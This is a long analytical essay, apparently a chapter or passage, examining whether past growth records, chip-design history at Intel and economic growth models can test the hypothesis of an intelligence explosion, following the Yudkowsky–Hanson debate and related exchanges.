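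The bird is a worse comparison for Yudkowsky's purposes. A wing's lift is proportional to the density of the air, so a climbing bird loses lift and stops far short of space. Extrapolating its climb is therefore too optimistic. Yudkowsky expects self-improving machines to rise sharply above the human trend, but the bird's case gives no reason to expect them to end up above the trend rather than below it.

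He also cites the Lucas critique, an argument from economics with the same structure. In the 1970s economists had a well-measured curve linking lower unemployment to higher inflation, based on data from a period when the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank tolerated more inflation in order to reduce unemployment, firms and workers came to expect inflation and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that predictions about a new policy should rest on deeper quantities, such as preferences and technology, that stay the same when policy changes. R(y) is meant to be such a quantity, since it should stay the same when the researchers' speed changes, while R(t) would not. However, economists had already seen their curve fail when Lucas wrote, and the deeper quantities still have to be estimated from some kind of data.

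Yudkowsky borrowed k from the uranium pile, which is a more instructive example, although he says he intends no argument by analogy. While k is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, or 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Readings taken while the pile is still safe therefore show how close it is to running away. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. In December 1942 his team pulled out a control rod in steps, and the neutron count levelled off after each step until the last, when it kept rising. They could do this because the feedback was already operating and they could vary it. Nobody has varied the feedback from machine intelligence to economic growth and measured the result.

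The running pile's output doubled every two minutes, at a k of 1.0006. This slow growth depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If k had been about 0.6 percent higher, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who saw only the two-minute doubling would not have known that such a small increase in k could make growth more than a thousand times as fast.

### Is it science?

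If past growth can't test the model, one might conclude that it isn't a scientific hypothesis. The applied mathematician David Sumpter said roughly this in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013), a guest post on the blog of the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström. Sumpter found nothing logically wrong with the arguments he had read, but called them "scientifically useless" because they had no connection to observation.

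Sumpter gives the example of a Mesopotamian who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and predicts flying machines that drop bombs on cities. The prediction comes true 5,000 years later. Sumpter holds that the Mesopotamian's neighbours were still right to call it nonsense, because, given a rolling chariot, flying bombers were far less probable than, say, a four-wheeled wagon.

His appeal to Bayes' theorem fails because the chariot would have rolled past whether or not aircraft lay in the distant future. Seeing it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gives the neighbours no reason to lower their initial probability of aircraft. The wagon also isn't a rival hypothesis, since both predictions came true.

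Sumpter also claims that a far-fetched model does badly once one averages over all possible values of its parameters. This is often correct, because a model that could have fitted almost any data assigns a low probability to the data observed. But it applies only to parameters that affect the probability of the data. If the growth record has a probability of 0.003 at every strength of the loop, the average is also 0.003, so not knowing the strength does not count against the model.

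Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied to Sumpter the next day. He was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He took Sumpter to be saying both that the subject is unscientific and that the event is very unlikely, and pointed out that neither claim implies the other. In response to the claim that the subject is unscientific, he noted that climate scientists make claims about the distant future that nobody can test today, but deduce them from components that can be tested, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. As an extreme example, he said there is overwhelming evidence that a newborn baby would not survive half an hour in a tank of fuming nitric acid, even though, as far as he knows, nobody has tried it.

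Häggström countered the second claim with an example from his own running. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, and he put his chance of finishing the next one at about 97 percent and of completing its first 500 metres at 99.5 percent. Finishing the race is many times harder than running the first 500 metres, but he judged it only slightly less likely.

In the comments, Sumpter said he had never claimed that an explosion was unlikely, only that he could build many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, each with many parameters he couldn't estimate. Häggström admitted that research on the subject was very poor compared with the established sciences. He asked whether Sumpter was demanding data that inform the models or data that prove an explosion possible and likely, and said he knew of none of the second kind. Sumpter said he wanted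 more of the first kind. He pointed out that Darwin had sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before sketching his tree of life. Häggström finally suggested that they disagreed about how much a science may rely on deduction for a given amount of data.

Häggström's logic was right, since testing a theory through its parts is ordinary science. One of the parts he lists in his climate example is water vapour feedback, in which warmer air holds more vapour and the vapour traps more heat. That loop is running now, and climate scientists can measure it. But in 2013 nobody had measured the loop that matters for an intelligence explosion, so Sumpter's complaint about parameters was fair at the time, though later measurements could answer it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9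 for three subfields of AI research.

Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, argued that all the evidence for attainable superintelligence showed only a "mere logical possibility". Häggström (2017) described their position as the view that people may assume superintelligence is out of reach this century until somebody builds one, much as they may believe that all swans are white until a black one appears. He imagined an opponent who insists just as confidently that superintelligence is within reach until somebody shows what prevents it. He rejected both positions and proposed the same burden of proof for each hypothesis. This doesn't require giving each a probability of 50 percent, but it does mean that Lappin and Dubhashi needed an argument for their low probability other than the absence of an explosion so far.

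## Whether the feedback loop was already running

As the second premise says, technology did not make researchers' brains faster or better during the past century. But researchers also work with tools. Two people who argued with Yudkowsky, ten years apart, thought this was enough to refute the third premise, that the feedback loop was absent.

In September 1998, Damien Sullivan objected to the phrase "constant, unenhanced minds". He wrote that programs that lay out a chip and simulate it before anyone builds it are a big enhancement, and that they run on chips. An engineer uses chip C0 to design the faster C1, then uses C1 to design C2. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without earlier chips, at least not in two years. He thought that keeping track of the design of a Pentium Pro, an Intel processor of the time, might exceed a human attention span even with plenty of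 paper. The passage he was answering had dismissed the world's computers as tiny compared with the sum of human thought. Sullivan replied that most human thought goes into seeing, hearing, talking and dealing with office politics. He preferred to compare the thought an engineer can commit to chip design with the power of the chips the engineer uses, though he didn't know how to estimate it.

Tim Tyler extended the argument in 2008, in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He granted that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel. But they also help the people who write Intel's software, design its monitors and keyboards, and put useful material on the internet, and this work in turn helps Intel's engineers. In his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler called the self-improving system the "man-machine symbiosis". He pointed to compilers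 and to programs that tidy up other programs, and expected humans to leave the loop gradually, as code reviews became rarer.

If Sullivan and Tyler are right, the growth record includes the loop's effects, and a century of steady 2 percent growth is evidence of how strong the loop is. Tyler went too far, though, when he argued that there would be no steady progress without such a loop. A growing number of researchers can produce steady progress with no help from their own inventions. He also traced the explosion back to the first animal brains. His essay quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years, while robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. If both count as part of the same explosion, we can learn almost nothing about a loop's speed from knowing that it exists.

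The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Recursive self-improvement* bases the distinction on the brain instead. It classes human progress so far as self-improvement but "not recursive", because people are born with the same hardware as fifty thousand years ago. This settles by definition what should be a question of degree. Yudkowsky had a better idea, which was to change a quantity and see whether its growth changes.

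### The friend with the bond

*Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a friend who earns 100,000 dollars a year and spends all of it. Yudkowsky persuades him to try compound interest, so the friend buys a ten-year bond for 10,000 dollars that pays 500 a year, spends the 500, and announces that he is now using the power of recursion. His earnings did raise his earning rate, but only once. His total earnings still grow linearly, by 100,500 dollars a year instead of 100,000.

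To test a savings plan, Yudkowsky drops an extra 10,000 dollars on the friend from the sky. With interest at 5 percent, the plans he considers respond like this:

| Plan | Extra amount invested | Extra income in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one bond and spend the interest | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a 100-dollar bond every year | 0 | 0 |
| Invest 0.1 percent of all income | 10 dollars | 50 cents |
| Invest half of all income | 5,000 dollars | 250 dollars |

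Buying a 100-dollar bond every year doesn't create a feedback loop, because the amount the friend invests doesn't depend on what he has earned. Investing 0.1 percent creates a lasting but weak loop. If the bonds grow only by reinvesting that share of their own interest, they double in about 14,000 years, compared with 28 years if he reinvests half. Yudkowsky put programs that optimise their own code in the same class as the single bond, because they speed themselves up once and then stop.

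So Yudkowsky's own account implies that the past feedback loop was not "absent". The third plan has a loop, but it would barely be visible in a record of the friend's income.

### Old computers for Intel's engineers

Yudkowsky then applied the test to chips. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 having to use computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn how they were built. He expected "not all that much" to happen in either case. He thought the 18-month doubling time might become 19 months with the older computers, or 17 with the newer ones. He said he had never worked at Intel and invited anyone who had to correct him.

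Ten years of doublings every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 100, and shortening the doubling time from 18 months to 17 speeds progress up by about 6 percent. Let e be the percentage by which progress speeds up when engineers get one percent more computing power. Yudkowsky's guess then puts e at about 0.012. If the researchers are themselves software running on the chips, e is 1. Yudkowsky noted that chips six doublings ahead would make everything such researchers did go 64 times as fast.

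A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel and run an AI lab in its process engineering area, thought the guess was wrong. He wrote that more computing power leads to faster progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small". A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chains of circuits allow. Engineers simulate the physics to find these chains and check their fixes, and better simulations let them design closer to the limit. Jed also described a colleague who worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope, wrote much of the control software, and used the tool to track down manufacturing faults that nobody else had been able to explain.

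Yudkowsky asked for a rough figure, and Jed's longer answer was more mixed. Jed considered a slightly different question, about a company whose computers are always ten years ahead or behind. He thought computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and much of the work on that process consists of physical experiments that a faster computer wouldn't speed up. Jed had never been a process designer, so he assumed, "very conservatively", that computing power made no difference to that work.

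On that assumption, the growth in transistor numbers would not have changed at all, an even smaller effect than Yudkowsky's one month. Intel would have used the extra computing power to simulate more radical designs and got more out of the same number of transistors. Jed thought the whole curve would become steeper if process development did scale with computing power, but he called this a very big "if". His testimony therefore implies that e is near 1 for the speed of designing a chip, and anywhere between 0 and 1 for the number of transistors on it.

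Some of Intel's publications bear on the part he was unsure about. Stettler and Krishnapura (2016), in *Moore's Law*, explained that until about 2006 an engineer could simulate a transistor on a deskside workstation in minutes or hours. Transistors then became so small that one stray atom could disturb the current, and Intel had to simulate individual atoms with quantum mechanics. Calculating a basic curve relating current to voltage for one such device would take nearly 15 years on a single processor core, and takes about a day on 20,000. Stettler and Krishnapura concluded that keeping up with Moore's law would be impossible without supercomputers. Intel sells processors for supercomputers, so "impossible" may be an exaggeration. Still, the link from computing power to process development seems to have been weak for most of the period Yudkowsky was discussing and to have become much stronger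 since.

Chip design already depended heavily on computers in 2008. Four months after the exchange, *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reported that Intel had 65,000 servers for design work, 70 percent of all its servers. Each chip required more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Yudkowsky had told another commenter that if Intel were stuck with 1998 hardware, it would build clusters of old machines and still spend an insignificant share of its income on them. If the old machines were a hundred times slower, Intel would need 6.5 million of them to match its 65,000 servers. At 1,000 dollars each, they would cost 6.5 billion dollars, before the software. Intel estimated in the early 2020s that design-software licences cost it about four dollars for every dollar it spent on servers.

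One piece of evidence favours Yudkowsky. Tapeout, the last step before a design goes to the factory, took 25 days for Intel's first processor with 65-nanometre features. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that it took 10 days for the first 45-nanometre one, after the company built a large computing cluster for the purpose. The 15 days saved are about 2 percent of a two-year product generation. The comparison understates the cluster's effect, because the newer chip needed more computation and tapeout is only one step. But it shows how a large speed-up in one stage can produce only a small speed-up in the whole process.

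The same problem comes up in the current debate about AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics who expect the physical processes involved in developing or producing hardware to hold back AI progress, however good the AI researchers are.

### If serial speed was the bottleneck

Yudkowsky thanked Jed and admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulation. Jed had said that Intel couldn't simply replace faster processors with more processors, because software that divides its work among many of them is hard to write and harder to change. By 2008 the speed of individual processors had stopped rising. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Intel needed faster processors, Moore's law should slow down, and he asked whether Jed would predict this, either immediately or in another five to ten years.

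Jed mostly didn't expect Intel's progress to suffer when processors stopped getting faster. Programmers had learned to make well-structured programs run almost proportionally faster on dozens of processor cores, and often on hundreds, so Intel could keep most of its growth in computing power. He expected trouble only with improvements that required completely new ways of simulating chips, and he couldn't say which those would be. Another commenter found this too convenient. If computing power was the bottleneck, either chip progress should slow when processors stopped getting faster, or Intel should be able to get ahead of schedule by buying more machines. Parallel software would have to improve at exactly the right rate for neither to happen.

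Chip progress did slow, but the cause is unclear. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) measured the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. A smooth exponential fits the data poorly because progress came in waves, each with at least a tenfold gain in about six years followed by at least three years of almost none. The last wave was halfway through in 2008, when processor speeds had already levelled off. Burg and Ausubel also found that miniaturisation had been slowing since 2000, which is too early for stalled processor speeds to be the whole explanation. They also mention the difficulty of printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light used, as manufacturers now do.

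Intel, meanwhile, bought more machines, as the sceptical commenter had said it could. By 2016 it had about 130,000 servers for chip design, and according to Stettler and Krishnapura its design computing had grown 46-fold since 2004. Serial speed was evidently one constraint among several, but it still mattered. Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput*, which covers processors from the 2020s, recommends high-frequency models for the most time-critical design jobs, with a gain of up to 14 percent per core.

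Intel's engineers received 46 times the computing power, but their problem grew too, from a workstation job to a supercomputer job. Yudkowsky's thought experiment changes the computers and leaves the engineering problem the same. Chips didn't improve any faster at Intel, but this doesn't show that e is close to zero, because progress might have slowed far more without the extra computing power.

### What "recursive" was supposed to mean

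In the same thread, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky used "recursive" to mean both growth that accelerates and a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next. The first definition leaves open whether a case such as sped-up researchers is recursive, and the second leaves open whether growth accelerates. He also found the model extremely stark, without the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models in economics.

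Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. He used "adding a recursion" to mean replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), the same change that turned calendar time into research time in the Moore's law example. Hanson pointed out that a system either satisfies the new equation or doesn't, and asked how Yudkowsky could then call Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had not sped up his own engineering enough to bring further inventions at the same rate.

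Yudkowsky also wrote that with sublinear returns the new version is slower than the original, but this isn't generally true. If F is the square root, the original is y = √t and the new version, once it gets going, is y = t²/4. The new version starts out behind but overtakes the original at a t of about 2.5. The example still supports Hanson, because the loop is closed and yet the percentage growth rate, which is the relevant measure, keeps falling as 2/t.

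When the discussion turned to Intel, Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky had dropped the differential equations and was again asking whether more of one thing helps another thing grow. Yudkowsky then wrote that recursion is a way in which one version of a system differs from another, not something that is true or false of a single system. For Intel, the question is whether having much more or much less computing power would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. If the change would be tremendous, the feedback loop might explain why Moore's law is exponential. Otherwise, the explanation must lie elsewhere. Perhaps customers care about multiples of computing power, so Intel spends only what it takes to deliver the next multiple.

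Hanson asked what separates "tremendous" from "fractional". He granted that Yudkowsky could perhaps define the difference in a very simple model, but didn't see how that definition would apply to a realistic one.

The number e partly answers the question, since it measures the response without our having to name it. But Hanson's difficulty remains, because e depends on what else stays fixed. Yudkowsky's own suggestion about customers is an example. If Intel aims to improve its chips by a set multiple every two years, faster computers might lead it to employ fewer engineers instead of finishing sooner. The test would then show no change in the doubling time even if computers did half the work. Jed also had to change the question before he could answer it. By 2013 Yudkowsky was calling the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is at least a matter of degree.

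### What steady progress implies about the loop

Even a weak loop should show up eventually if nothing counteracts it. Suppose the doubling time starts at 18 months, the number of engineers is fixed, and improvements never get harder. With Yudkowsky's e of 0.012, the doubling time falls to 14 months within 40 years. With an e of 0.1, computing power becomes infinite in less than 22 years. The doubling time of actual chips instead rose from 17 months to 33. The record therefore rules out any loop of much strength combined with constant difficulty.

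Making chips faster did get harder, and that can hide the feedback loop. If d is the percentage by which the work for the next doubling grows when chips become one percent faster, then the growth rate of computer speed s is proportional to n·s^(e − d), where n is the number of researchers. In the earlier illustration, the number of researchers doubles every ten years and computer speed every two. Growth stays steady at that rate only if d exceeds e by 0.2. The record therefore determines the difference between difficulty and feedback, but not the size of either.

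That matters once the researchers run on the chips, because e then becomes 1 while d stays the same. The table assumes the first doubling after the switch takes two years.

| e before the switch | Extra work for each doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until speed is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 (Yudkowsky's guess) | 16 percent | 58 percent | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 62 percent | 81 percent | 10.7 years |
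| 0.8 | 100 percent | 100 percent | never |
| 1 (fully linear) | 130 percent | 115 percent | never |

All four rows are consistent with the same steady growth in the past. If the loop was already stronger, an explosion is less likely, because chips needed more help from computers just to keep improving at their usual pace. Tyler drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that the explosion was under way. With an e of 0.8, the result is exactly exponential, which is the possibility Sullivan raised at the end of his message when he asked why it should be explosive.

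The dispute about Intel's computers therefore affects what the record of chip progress implies about an intelligence explosion. If Yudkowsky's guess is right, decades of steady progress can be read as a sign that improvements get harder only slowly, but if Jed's "close to linear" covers the whole of chip development, the same decades can be read as evidence against an explosion. Deciding between these readings requires a separate measurement of e, and the best available testimony is consistent with almost any value between 0 and 1.

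The loop was also most likely to be strong in chips. Most research in the past century had nothing to do with making computers, and its results reached economic output slowly, mixed with other influences, including the much older loop from population to ideas. The loop was therefore probably too weak to measure in the economy as a whole, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1. Suppose that one in ten versions of the loop model, those with strong feedback from ordinary tools and little rise in difficulty, would have produced a visible acceleration by now, and that the other nine fit the record as well as the rival does. The ratio is then 0.9, and a starting confidence of 20 percent in the loop model falls to about 18 percent.

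## Where support can come from if not from the past century

If the growth record lowers a starting confidence of 20 percent only to about 18, the result depends almost entirely on the reasons for choosing 20. Hanson would base the starting figure on ideas about growth that researchers have tried out on familiar cases, and on a rough frequency of past accelerations. Yudkowsky would base it on an understanding of how minds and research work, checked against records of brains, chess programs and chips.

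### Ideas with a track record

Hanson stated his rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", one of the 2008 blog posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He argued that inventing new mechanisms and categories is far too easy, so people should test them where they know a lot before relying on them where they know little. For example, someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great leaps should check whether it also explains ordinary insights, because those are far more common.

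Hanson thought economics was the best source of tested ideas about growth. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he wrote that he relied most on the literature on economic growth. *Foom Debate, Again* explains that economies increase people's capacity to get all sorts of things they value, whereas most other research on growth covers much narrower systems. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but argued that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years while overall growth has jumped only three times. One more factor is therefore unlikely to cause a jump unless tested ideas suggest it is unusually powerful. In *Vet Abstractions*, he still calls reliance on untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

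The closest thing Hanson found to a test of self-improving tools was Douglas Engelbart's career. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could see, its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. This is some evidence against a small team getting far ahead of everyone else, but it is weaker because Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

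Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have foreseen the rise of human intelligence using only ideas testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that observers at that time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. So someone who follows his rule of relying on tested ideas can miss something really new. But dropping the rule wouldn't have helped those observers much, since they would still have had to pick the right untested idea from many wrong ones.

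### Three accelerations

The three jumps Hanson counts are the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He treated history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, and used a formula that lets one mode replace another suddenly or gradually. The May 2000 revision of the paper gives these results, with the growth of animal brains added as a possible earlier mode:

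| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In each growth mode, the economy grew between 140 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the next mode brings a similar increase, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In 1998 he had told the Extropians mailing list to expect a doubling time of about two years.

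The precision of the forecast comes from the formula. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponential curves, which split the industrial era into an early mode that doubled every 58 years and a later one that doubled every 15. Its average error was 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the version in the table and 10 percent for a single hyperbola. But the sum puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Two curves that fit two million years of growth about equally well can thus give next doubling times that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

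Hanson preferred the version in the table, but it did worse when he tested both on data that ended in 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred version 22-fold. The preferred version has also had a poor start to this century. It treats the present as the middle of a slow transition towards a 6.3-year doubling time, with farming and industry contributing equally in 2020. Growth should then have been the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year, whereas official figures for the 2010s show about 3 percent. (Hanson's series makes a larger allowance for new kinds of goods, so the comparison is rough.)

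The early data are weak too. Nobody recorded the output of hunters, so the figures in the series are inferred from population, and the estimates of prehistoric population come from genetic evidence and much guesswork. Hanson replaced some forty-year-old figures from a single source, but only two data points still cover most of the two million years.

In *Foom Debate, Again* he makes a weaker claim. He denies that any hidden law requires such events to have the same causes or to happen at particular times, and calls the three cases a "useful if weak data-driven prior". The cases show that large, sudden and lasting accelerations are very rare.

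How rare transitions are depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Farming and industry are two transitions in two million years, which gives the next century a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Hanson counts doublings instead, and the table has two transitions in about 26 of them. At one doubling every 15 years, the next century holds nearly seven more, and the chance of a transition comes to about 40 percent. This is another form of the earlier choice between calendar time and research time, and we can't tell from the three cases which measure is right. Counting doublings makes more sense if people in a bigger economy make more attempts at finding a faster way to grow, which is one of the explanations Hanson considers, but then the estimate rests mostly on an idea about causes.

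Hanson also infers from these cases that each acceleration spread its gains more equally than the last, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily between competitors. If that continues, a single AI project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind. Three cases are very few for a trend, but Hanson does offer an explanation, and we can ask whether it would apply to a company that keeps its AI's improvements secret.

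### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that everyone picks different cases. He called this "reference class tennis", a reference class being the group of past cases that someone uses to judge a new one. The answers he had met had almost nothing in common:

| Whose comparison | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Farming and industry | A much faster economy with many competing AIs |
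| Kurzweil | Moore's law | Smooth progress that benefits humanity |
| Perry Metzger | Biological evolution | Ruthless competition, as in nature |
| A commenter on the blog Less Wrong | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing, since such beliefs have a "0% success rate" |

Predicting from past cases has experimental support in ordinary situations. Psychologists found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that one Christmas is much like another. The method should do worse when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, and he takes the disagreement over which old cases to use as a sign that an intelligence explosion is such a case.

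Hanson replied that he had never claimed to have the one true analogy. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky has his own favourite precedents, the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans. The complaint therefore applies to both men. Yudkowsky's defence is that he has some idea how to proceed when people disagree about causes, but knows of no procedure for choosing between two reference classes. With causes, he can ask which proposed cause is simpler and what else it implies.

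In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to test forecasts that extend a trend without explaining it. Under this test, a model is flawed if history could easily have gone differently in a way that changed the forecast or the event it predicts, but not both. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's growth modes and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns both fail, because they rely on trends from the distant past that could easily have been different. He judged Moore's law more favorably because real economic crises had hardly disturbed it.

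Suppose industry had taken off nine centuries earlier, in Song-dynasty China. Farming would then have been the dominant mode of growth for one fewer doubling. If modes tend to last for similar numbers of doublings, the industrial era should also be one doubling shorter, a difference of 6 to 15 years, even though a thinking machine would be no easier to build. If farming economies had instead grown half as fast as they did, the forecast for the next doubling time would widen slightly, to between one and three weeks. Hanson's model therefore fails Armstrong's test, but in these examples its forecasts change little compared with the effect of swapping one well-fitting formula for the other.

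The test also relies on someone's judgement about which alternative histories were likely. If an unknown cause was sustaining a trend, histories that depart from it may have been much less likely than they seem.

### Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's theory

In June 2008 Hanson tried to hold Yudkowsky's own theory to the standard he recommended. Yudkowsky had described history as a sequence of processes that search for better designs, such as natural selection and human thought. In his account, most discoveries don't change the process itself, but a few, like sex in evolution or science in human culture, improve it and speed up everything that follows. A machine that could rewrite its own code would change the process at the deepest level.

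Hanson turned this into a ranking in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. Under the ranking, natural selection itself and human culture should have brought the largest accelerations, cells, sex, writing and science much smaller ones, and ordinary inventions smaller ones still. He compared the ranking with a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five belonged in the middle group, and none belonged in the top group. Hanson admitted that fossils are a poor guide to the biggest innovations, and concluded only that they did not strongly support the ranking.

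Hanson thought the later record was a clearer test. The jumps in growth at the arrival of humans, farming and industry look similar in size, whereas the theory implies that the first was far larger. The theory also seems to imply that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry. Hanson rejected both explanations. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, and he guessed that industry had to wait for networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

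Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he hadn't considered farming as a major innovation. He then fitted it in, arguing that farming fed a hundred times as many people, though less well than before, which put more brains to work, and that the surplus later supported cities, specialists and writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future improvement to the search process to cause an acceleration if past accelerations had nothing to do with such improvements.

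Yudkowsky replied more fully in "Observing Optimization" that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. The theory is about how fast a process finds new designs, and numbers of animals or tons of grain can be a very indirect sign of that. He imagined a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It replaces the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the same food supports about 9 percent fewer wolves, so the population falls even though evolution has made progress. Better weapons can also shrink a human population. To measure the effect of sex on evolution, he would look at how quickly new genes replace old ones and how much genetic complexity a species can maintain, but he thought that connecting these measures to the fossil record was difficult and controversial even for biologists.

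This is a fair defence of the theory against that test, but it makes the theory harder to use. If better ways of finding designs raise output only after a long and uncertain delay, then anyone who predicts a sudden rise in output from self-improving AI has to explain why the delay will be short this time. Yudkowsky can say that a program's discoveries about its own design go directly back into the program. That is a reason to expect the program to improve faster, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question for the economy.

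The reply also leaves few ways to test the theory. Yudkowsky said the theory had lots of adjustable quantities and that wishing wouldn't make it simpler. Hanson commented that if the theory doesn't connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to some other data, because otherwise he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in it.

### More than one theory fits

Yudkowsky then questioned how much the economists' tests can show. His example in "Underconstrained Abstractions" was a theory in which people make new ideas by combining old ones, three at a time. With 100 ideas there are 161,700 combinations, and with 200 there are 1.3 million, so there are soon far more ideas than people can explore. Growth then depends on the number of explorers. If this theory fits the data, the fit confirms only that ideas outnumber the people available to work on them, and any other formula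 with that result would fit equally well. The data don't test whether ideas combine in threes, and that detail matters as soon as machines make explorers plentiful.

Yudkowsky objected to applying the theory to a new situation on the basis of tests that had never covered the relevant part. He had no objection to it as economics. Hanson replied that he had never asked anyone to "verify" a theory, only to "vet and validate" it, and that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing the economic models with data and with each other. He thought Yudkowsky was asking people to trust his own new theories without any such vetting.

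Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that by 1970 a computer could run a human-level researcher at normal speed. He asked whether chips would have improved faster after that, and which tested ideas Hanson used to decide. Hanson offered his model of an economy with emulated workers, a model he called early and crude. Yudkowsky objected that it took Moore's law as given and included no minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions can be added to a tested model before it counts as untested.

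Hanson answered that economists start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky objected that extra people can't replace extra speed, and that whoever owns chips a hundred times as fast can choose between more researchers and faster ones, so their research would speed up at least a hundredfold. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately in research. By then he, like Yudkowsky, was extending the tested model, and no past test could show which extension was right.

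### Which return curves the past excludes

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a way to make such disputes more exact. Each side would state its position as growth curves that relate what goes into improving minds to what comes out, and say which curves it thinks past observations exclude. Somebody would then combine everyone's curves in a common model, which would ideally give simpler curves a higher starting probability, update on the historical evidence and average over the curves that remained. Unlike a single best-fit curve, the result should stay as uncertain as the evidence is. He expected at most "a handful of yeses and nos" from this method.

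He already believed that history rules out most regular curves that would not lead to an explosion. But the paper leaves the calculation as an open problem, so his belief rests on informal arguments, mainly about the brains of human ancestors and about chess.

Yudkowsky mainly argues against the law that each equal gain in ability multiplies the required effort by a constant, so that ability grows with the logarithm of effort. Under that law, self-improvement fizzles out. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he argues that this refutes any model in which better thinking always requires exponentially more hardware. Hanson found the factor of four "far from sufficient" to show that evolution had not met diminishing returns. A factor of four is two doublings, and nobody knows how many units of ability separate a person from a chimpanzee, so a logarithmic law with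 large enough units also fits. The comparison does exclude a law that requires a hundredfold increase in brain size for that step.

Yudkowsky's better argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking brought little extra benefit, the saved energy should have gone to something else, such as the immune system, and brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so improvements in the brain's design must have raised the value of adding more brain, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he adds that the growth of brains is therefore not direct evidence of how intelligence increases with size.

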